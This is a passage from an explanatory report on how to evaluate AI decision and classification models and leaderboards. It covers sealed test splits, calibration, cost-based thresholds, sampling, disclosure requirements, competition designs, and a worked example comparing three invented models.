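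In the crash reports that Rafe and Das studied, the factors they could check were rare, appearing in between 0.43% and 3.63% of crashes according to the official records. A program that always answered "no" would meet a target of at most 5% errors for each factor without finding a single case. Rafe and Das therefore looked only at the reports that Jev flagged. They found that a person would have to read 0.8% of those reports for 90% of the automatically accepted flags to be right.

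Jev gives probabilities in steps of 0.01, and in 2.4 million answers to yes/no questions it never returned zero. Its average probability therefore can't fall below 1%. If a factor is present in 0.43% of reports, anyone who used that average to estimate how common it is would get more than double the true rate.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should judge a classifier's predicted probabilities across a range of thresholds and class mixes. That would help buyers whose threshold or share of harmful messages differs from the evaluator's.

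### A different task

A sealed split tests a model on new items, but usually on the same tasks as the public split. Models can rank differently on other tasks.

In *Decision model benchmark*, Bennett (2026) compared eight decision models on three tasks: detecting invented claims in answers, judging the output of language models, and choosing which tool or skill an AI agent should use. The leading models were close in accuracy but differed in speed, cost and sensitivity to the wording of the question. Because their accuracy was so close, a different choice of tasks could easily change which model ranks first.

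Bennett works for Arize, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems and offers Jev as a judge in one of its products. The company benefits when developers decide they need to test models, and the article invites readers to book a demonstration. Confirmation from someone with no commercial interest would therefore be useful, although Arize's interest is not a reason to favor a particular model.

Zinner's tests show larger differences. In one, the correct answer was missing from the list, and the models had to indicate that instead of answering that they lacked information. Microsoft-Decision-1 and Clef Flash did this in all 12 cases, Perplexity Decider in 9, and Clef, the larger Cloudflare model, in 4. If all the models faced the same 12 cases, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between Clef Flash and Clef, but it could easily explain Perplexity Decider's three misses.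 In a simpler version, where the models only had to choose "none of these", all four were right every time.

Zinner also tried the models on a real job, sorting news stories for a newsletter's editors. The newsletter had marked 79 of 220 past stories as important. Perplexity put 56 of them in the top half of its ranking and Jev put 49 there, compared with about 40 for a random order. The newsletter's two existing scores put 57 and 64 there, although the better of the two may have used information that the models didn't have.

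In a second comparison, on 169 stories, the newsletter's own scoring rules placed 50 of the 59 important stories in the top half, and Jev placed 39 there. The labels came from the newsletter's earlier decisions, so they may favor rules written by the same people. Still, the useful comparison for this job was with the system already in place, which no leaderboard includes.

Ibrahim and Zaki provide the broadest evidence, with 18 tasks of up to 500 items each. The table shows five of these tasks. The scores are macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each category) multiplied by 100.

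| Task | Jev | Open 0.6-billion-parameter decision model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English features | 64.0 | 5.7 | 39.6 | 59.8 |
| Figurative language | 86.3 | 30.1 | 78.5 | 92.5 |
| Emotion | 48.4 | 49.7 | 45.5 | 56.5 |
| Empathy | 26.9 | 30.7 | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| Predicting toxic conversations | 50.2 | 33.3 | 59.9 | 61.7 |

Jev beat Claude Haiku by 24 points on Indian English and lost to it by 10 on toxic conversations. The tiny open model did very poorly on Indian English but scored slightly higher than Jev on emotion and empathy. Those small leads may be chance, and on empathy all four models scored below the 33.3 expected from guessing. An average over the five tasks would favor Gemini, but that average doesn't help someone who works only on Indian English.

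Jev's performance had no statistically significant relationship with any of the task features tested, such as the number of options and the length of the text, though 15 tasks are too few to rule one out. A buyer therefore can't safely infer a model's rank on a new task from a description of that task.

### Testing on one's own data

A company can check for most of these problems with a few hundred of its own examples. It may already have answers for them, since many support systems record which team resolved each ticket. Levin (*Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, 2026) advises checking that a stored answer is correct and that it answers the question the model will face. For example, the team that resolved a ticket may not be the one that should have received it first.

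Collecting new labels doesn't have to take long. Three people made 5,024 judgments for Rafe and Das at a median of 7.4 seconds each, which at that pace is about ten hours of work in total. The labelers saw the same instructions as Jev but not its answers, which could have influenced theirs.

How many examples a company needs depends on what it wants to measure:

- Fifty labels may be enough to correct overconfidence with a single temperature, as they were in Islam's test.
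- For overall accuracy, 400 random tickets give a 95% range of about 3.5 points either way if the model is right 85% of the time.
- For the share of alarms that are right, 200 random alarms from the filter in the example above would give a range of about 5 points either way.
- For the share of harmful messages that a filter catches, only the harmful ones count. If they make up 1% of the traffic, 1,000 random messages contain about ten, which is too few.

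Rare cases therefore need a different sampling method. Rafe and Das divided the reports into five bands by Jev's probability and aimed to label 30 or 40 from each band for every question. They then weighted the results to match the full set of reports. This produces far more uncertain and positive cases than a random sample, but it loses some precision. Their 2,416 usable judgments carried about as much information as 1,265 unweighted ones.

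The company should count false alarms and misses separately, because they rarely cost the same. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, the cheapest threshold follows from the two costs. Flagging an item with probability p of being harmful costs (1 − p) × F on average, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through costs p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

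p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $1 of staff time and a miss costs $19, the threshold is 0.05, well below the default of 0.50. If the probabilities aren't well calibrated, the company can instead try several thresholds on labeled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

These choices can overfit to the examples, so the company needs a sealed split of its own. With 600 labeled tickets, it could use 200 to choose the model, wording, option order and threshold, and keep the other 400 for one final test. Questions about the same ticket should all go into the same part. If there are too few labels to divide, five-fold cross-validation, which Husain and Saha recommend, makes better use of them. The company would split the examples into five parts, choose the threshold on four, measure the result on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test.

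The sealed tickets should preferably be the most recent, since a model that does well on last year's data may do worse on this year's. In the search test by Zhuang and colleagues, Clef Flash was about as good as Jev on judgments from 2020, after correction, but clearly worse on the 2021 collection. The company should also run its existing system on the sealed tickets, as Zinner did with the news rules, to see whether a new model is worth adopting.

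Accuracy results apply only to the model version tested. Husain and Saha published their comparison on 20 October, and on 16 November Liquid AI announced replacements for both of its models in that comparison (*d1.2*, 2026). Rafe and Das recorded the version that TypeSafe's service reported with every answer so they would notice a change. A company that also records the version knows when to repeat its test, preferably on tickets that have arrived since the last one.

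## What to require before trusting a ranking

A company that tests models on its own tickets still has to choose which three or four to test, and a leaderboard is the obvious place to look. How far the company can rely on the ranking depends on what the evaluator and the developers disclose.

| Who | Requirement | Main cost | What stays uncertain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | both accuracies, with item counts and standard errors | almost none | whether a gap or a lead is chance |
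| Evaluator | ties between models that the test can't separate | a short program | whether first place means anything |
| Evaluator | gaps of reference models | running and checking about 20 more models | whether the sealed items are harder |
| Evaluator | limits on submissions and rounded scores | slower feedback | how far tuning could have raised a score |
| Evaluator | a log of every use of the sealed split | minutes per test | how many chances a developer had to pick a lucky version |
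| Evaluator | a schedule for replacing and publishing items | writing and labeling new items | whether old items have leaked, and how many labels are wrong |
| Evaluator | a hash of the sealed items, published before testing | minutes | whether the evaluator changed the items after seeing results |
| Evaluator | who paid for the test and who has seen the items | perhaps a sponsor or client | whether a ranked developer had access |
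| Developer | exact weights or version | little for open models, a promised freeze for hosted ones | which model the score describes |
| Developer | a statement on training data | a search of the fine-tuning data | whether test items were in it |
| Developer | number of variants tried | keeping a count | how much luck went into choosing this one |

Most of these cost so little that expense can't explain their absence. The costly one is a regular supply of new items.

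### Ties, reference models and feedback

Leaderboards often rank models whose scores are too close to separate. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) describes VIDRAFT's audit of 44 leaderboards, 11 of which were led by VIDRAFT's own model. On MMLU-Pro, that model led by 0.12 points, or about 14 of 12,032 questions. Treating the two scores as independent gives the lead a standard error of about 0.42 points. A paired comparison would be more precise, but the lead would be significant only if the two models disagreed on at most about 50 questions. Each model got more than 1,400 wrong, so they almost certainly disagreed on many more than 50.

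An evaluator can show ties by giving each model a range of ranks. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a model that is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than five has a range of 3 to 15. To calculate these ranges, the evaluator needs the number of items on which each pair of models disagreed. A leaderboard with 174 models has 15,051 pairs, which a program can compare in seconds.

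Small reference models are also cheap to run. Testing 20 of them, each on 400 public and 400 sealed items, would take 16,000 decisions and cost about $4 even at the price of GPT-5.6 Luna on JevBench. Most of the work is checking that the reference models were not trained on the items.

Rounding sealed scores to whole points hides small changes from developers, and readers lose little because a 400-item split is too small to measure those changes reliably. Rounding would not stop a determined attack, so the evaluator should also limit how many versions each developer can submit, counting all of a developer's accounts together. A rule like the Ladder's, which shows a new score only when it is clearly higher than the old one, would reduce the feedback further.

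### A record for the sealed items

For each run, the log of sealed tests needs only the date, the model version, who received the questions and who saw the score. A reader can then tell whether a sealed result is the developer's only one or the best of ten. The log also shows which companies had to be sent the questions because their models run only on their own servers.

Cruz and Aji recommend encrypting the sealed tasks and publishing a cryptographic hash of the encrypted file. A hash, like the one Benchmark Heaven publishes with its results, is a digital fingerprint of a file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. When the evaluator later releases the encrypted file and its key, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the tasks are the original ones. Publishing a separate hash for each yes/no answer would reveal the answers, because anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and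 see which matched. A hash can't show that the labels are correct or that nobody else has seen the items.

Sealed items need a retirement date because every hosted test and every published score exposes them further. Publishing them after they are retired lets outsiders look for wrong labels, which FrontierMath's secrecy made difficult. When the evaluator replaces them, it should run some models on both the old and new sets to measure the difference in difficulty. Labeling a few hundred items takes hours, but finding or writing realistic ones takes longer.

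### What developers should disclose

If a model's weights are open, a hash of them identifies exactly what the evaluator tested. The developer of a hosted model can only name a version and promise not to change it during the test.

A useful training-data statement lists the base model, the parts of each dataset the developer used, and the source of any synthetic examples. It also describes how the developer searched the training data for test items, since a search for exact copies misses paraphrases.

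Outsiders can't verify how many variants a developer tried. A developer who tried 2,000 has a reason to report 20, so readers can learn more from a high reported count than from a low one. The evaluator's log is better evidence, but it covers only the variants the evaluator tested.

### Five proposals for better tests

Five published proposals address parts of this problem, mostly with large language models in mind.

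| Proposal | When outsiders see the test items | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Competitions | after the contest, if at all | clues to the answers that organizers left in the data |
| Sealed exam | within weeks of the results | too few tasks to represent real use |
| Audit trail | depends on the test | leakage that the checks don't detect |
| Construct-validity checklist | depends on the test | cheating by a developer |
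| Shared code and records | usually before the test | memorized answers, which a model repeats on every run |

The main disagreement is over whether outsiders must be able to repeat a test. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) would give up repeatability to prevent leakage. They would treat a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. By that rule, testing Jev once would make every sealed item in the test count as leaked. They want evaluators to rely on competitions in which all entrants face new items at the same time.

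Some competitions test entries on data that does not exist when entries close. The Konwinski Prize organizers froze the submitted models for three months, then tested them on software issues reported in the meantime. In the CAFA 5 contest, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before laboratories had found out. The same method would suit ticket classifiers. An evaluator could freeze the models on 1 January and test them on January's tickets, which cannot be in anyone's training data.

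Competitions can leak answers too, as Sculley and colleagues acknowledge. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organizers had processed the files in order of class, so the timestamps revealed the answers. Competitions also suit some decision models poorly. Kaggle can guarantee secrecy only when entrants upload their models to its offline servers, so Jev could take part only if TypeSafe handed over the weights. Sculley and colleagues wrote the paper as current or former Kaggle staff. Google owns Kaggle, as they disclose, and sells a decision model. Their case against published tests is strong, but they have an interest in calling competitions the gold standard.

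Cruz and Aji want both secrecy and repeatability, at different times. Their sealed exam would run as follows:

1. For four to six weeks, anyone may propose tasks. People whose tasks the organizers accept may not enter a model in the same round.
2. A committee takes four weeks to choose and seal the tasks.
3. Developers have four to six weeks to submit models, which they may not change after the deadline.
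4. The organizers run every model with the same program, in one to two weeks.
5. The organizers publish the results and, two to four weeks later, the tasks and the code.

The rules are public from the start, but the organizers keep even the types of task secret. This suits general decision models better than a classifier built only to route tickets. If the organizers find a scoring bug, they must disclose it and rerun every model. They would also repeat a few items to catch hosted models that change during the test, and list hosted models separately because their results are harder to verify.

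A full round would take 15 to 22 weeks, and Cruz and Aji suggest holding one a year. Their pilot would have five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 items each. Many models would tie on a task with only 100 items.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would report how people reviewed the items, what they removed, how the evaluator checked for leakage and how uncertain the score is. It would also state any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't mention. If part of the test is cleaner than the rest, the evaluator would publish a second score for that part. When OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-bench Pro, it published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders couldn't recalculate scores using only the sound tasks.

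For a ticket classifier, a requirement not stated in the question might be a rule that every payroll problem is labeled urgent. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal tests. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its own "Expert-SWE" test without describing what was in it.

The 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks is mainly about construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues recommend that evaluators:

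- define what they want to measure
- keep unrelated skills from affecting the score
- choose representative items
- explain the limits of any reused data
- prepare for contamination
- use statistics to compare models
- study the errors
- justify the test's relevance to real use

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, while 27.0% used at least some data chosen because it was easy to get. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also did not test whether benchmarks that follow its advice predict real performance better. Even so, this proposal deals most directly with the problem of choosing the wrong items, which secrecy and hashes can't fix.

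EvalEval, a coalition of research institutions, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) focus on making results repeatable. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 points. In February 2026 EvalEval launched Every Eval Ever, a shared format and database for results. The database holds more than 22,000 model results on 2,200 benchmarks, converted from 31 formats. EvalEval's Evaluation Cards show developers' own results beside those of outside evaluators and mark what nobody has disclosed.

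*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes inspect_evals, a public collection of more than 70 evaluations that AISI helped create. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presents the two groups' joint work. Shared code and records would help explain why Jevals and Benchmark Heaven measured different response times for Jev, but they can't reveal memorization, because a model that has learned the answers gets the same high score every time.

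An evaluator could combine most of these ideas by freezing the models, testing them on new items, and publishing the items afterward with an audit trail in the shared format. The proposals conflict mainly over fixed public tests. EvalEval and AISI want to make these tests repeatable, while Sculley and colleagues consider them already leaked.

### What existing leaderboards require

AtomixLabs' *Neo Open SLM Leaderboard* (2026) ranks language models with fewer than 150 million parameters, mostly on multiple-choice tests, so the task is close to classification. Developers must publish working weights and submit their raw results. AtomixLabs then reruns every model on its own hardware and rejects a submission if the scores differ by more than a standard error. It also bans training on test items or paraphrases of them.

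Developers must also have trained the base model themselves. This rule keeps several versions of one company's model from filling the ranking, and it lets each developer search all of its own training data. But the rules don't require anyone to publish that data, and there is no sealed split. In an experiment, models with 69 million parameters memorized whole benchmarks, and such a model would pass the re-run. Enforcing the ban on contamination therefore depends on AtomixLabs noticing something suspicious.

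The main Neo score puts guessing at 0 and a perfect result at 100. On a test with two options, an accuracy of 65% becomes 30. The rescaling doubles both the gaps between models and the standard error on that test, so a lead of 2 points on the new scale is 1 point of accuracy.

Hugging Face has a stronger check, but hardly anyone seems to use it. *Community Evals* (2026) introduced a "verified" badge for results that others can reproduce. A result gets the badge only if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with AISI's software. VIDRAFT's audit in October 2026 found that none of 1,108 results had the badge. Readers have to take the developers' word for these results, which may still be accurate. Sixteen of the 44 first-place results came with no notes on how they were measured.

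Notes on how a score was calculated can matter. VIDRAFT's model scored 100 on AIME 2026, a math test, when only the most common of its 16 answers to each question counted. Its single answers had an average accuracy of 98.75%.

A few small leaderboards already meet some of the requirements. astro-tools' *Leaderboard*, which tests language models for the gmat-copilot assistant, ranks them by sealed score and also lists the public score and the gap between the two. It gives each recorded set of public answers a hash, and anyone can recalculate the public scores. But it treats a large gap as overfitting without using reference models to measure the difficulty of the splits. The public split has only 51 prompts, so the public score of 80.4% in its sample entry has a standard error of 5.6 points.

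Other sites have each adopted a single rule. Codesota's *The editorial standard of evidence* (2026) says the site never mixes private-test and public scores in one ranking, whereas the Full score of the Jev Decision Index combines them. Bench Labs replaced a collection of scoring programs with one public script. BenchHub runs 95 leaderboards, including some for text classification, and scores predictions that developers upload. The evaluator doesn't have to run the models, but an uploaded file of answers doesn't prove that a particular model produced them.

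### Cost, speed and the evaluator's power

Volunteers run many of these leaderboards, and a long list of requirements could make them give up. Computing costs little for small classifiers, as the $4 estimate for reference models suggests, but manual work is a bigger burden. AtomixLabs has to check custom code by hand for more than 140 models. A volunteer could start with item counts, standard errors, a hash and a log, and add new items once a year.

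Evaluators can also save effort by running some models on fewer items. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a free tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. If the leaders score 85%, a classifier with 60% accuracy after 100 items is about five standard errors behind, so more testing won't put it among them. Stopping early also sends fewer sealed questions to hosted services. Stopping as soon as one model takes the lead would be a mistake, because the lead could be due to luck.

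Developers object to slower feedback, and the objection is fair because models change quickly. Liquid AI replaced two models within a month of an outside comparison. Developers can still use the public split every day, or a middle set like the one Vals AI licenses. Sculley and colleagues defend deadlines by pointing out that combining the best entries to a Kaggle contest rarely improves on the winner, which suggests that the entrants had found nearly everything in the data. That doesn't help a developer who finishes a better model the day after the deadline. Sealed tests every three months would be a reasonable compromise if the leaderboard shows the date and version of each result.

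The hardest objection is that secret items and strict rules give the evaluator more control over companies' reputations. AtomixLabs lists public models whether or not their developers agree, so developers can't hide bad results. It also reserves the right to remove a model on "reasonable suspicion" of cheating, even if no written rule covers the case, and its rules don't describe an appeal process. Some discretion is necessary because nobody can list every trick in advance, but a mistaken removal could do real harm to a small developer.

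Cruz and Aji would divide the work among four groups that would separately set the rules, hold the tasks, run the models and write the report. They would also let developers appeal scoring errors. A leaderboard with two volunteers can't do all that, but it can publish the reason for each removal and test a suspected model on reworded items before removing it.

### Reading three invented models

Suppose that a leaderboard has 400 separate tickets in each split, and that its reference models average 90% on the public split and 85% on the sealed one. Their gap is therefore 5 points. Model A now has two rivals:

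| Model | Public accuracy | Sealed accuracy | Gap | Standard error of gap | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 85% | 8 | 2.2 | 3 |
| B | 88% | 87% | 1 | 2.3 | −4 |
| C | 90% | 86% | 4 | 2.3 | −1 |

The public order is A, C, B, and the sealed order is the exact reverse. Suppose that the evaluator also publishes the counts that McNemar's test needs to show whether either order is more than chance:

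| Pair | Public items only one got right | z | Sealed items only one got right | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 35, B 15 | 2.83 | B 28, A 20 | 1.15 |
| A and C | A 27, C 15 | 1.85 | C 22, A 18 | 0.63 |
| C and B | C 26, B 18 | 1.21 | B 20, C 16 | 0.67 |

With three pairs to compare, a threshold of about 2.4 is safer than the usual 1.96. None of the sealed differences is near that threshold, so all three models are tied on the sealed split. A is clearly ahead of B on the public split, but developers could tune their models to those items.

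The reversal between A and B is unlikely to be chance. A's gap is 7 points larger than B's, and the paired counts give that difference a standard error of about 2.5 points, so z is 2.8. Harder sealed items can't explain the difference if they affect both models equally.

The scores don't show which of the two models is unusual. A's excess gap, at 3 points, is 1.4 standard errors above zero, and B's, at −4 points, is 1.7 below. A's public score or B's sealed score may be inflated. The sealed tickets may also differ in a way that hurts A in particular, for example by being too long for its software.

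The disclosures are useful here. Suppose A's developer reports scoring 300 variants on the public split and, according to the log, the evaluator tested B once, on its own computers. The most likely explanation would then be that A's developer tuned the model. If B's developer had instead received the sealed questions for nine earlier versions, according to the log, B's score would need a closer look.

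The evidence does not support ranking the three by accuracy in either case. The leaderboard should list them as tied, and buyers should choose by price, speed and a test on their own tickets.

If each split had 2,000 tickets and the percentages stayed the same, B's lead over A on the sealed tickets would be 2.6 standard errors. C would still be tied with both, so the possible ranks would be 1 to 2 for B, 1 to 3 for C and 2 to 3 for A. A's excess gap would be about 3 standard errors above zero, and B's would be nearly 4 below. The evaluator could rank B above A on the sealed tickets, but should first check the log for any sign that B's developer had seen those tickets.
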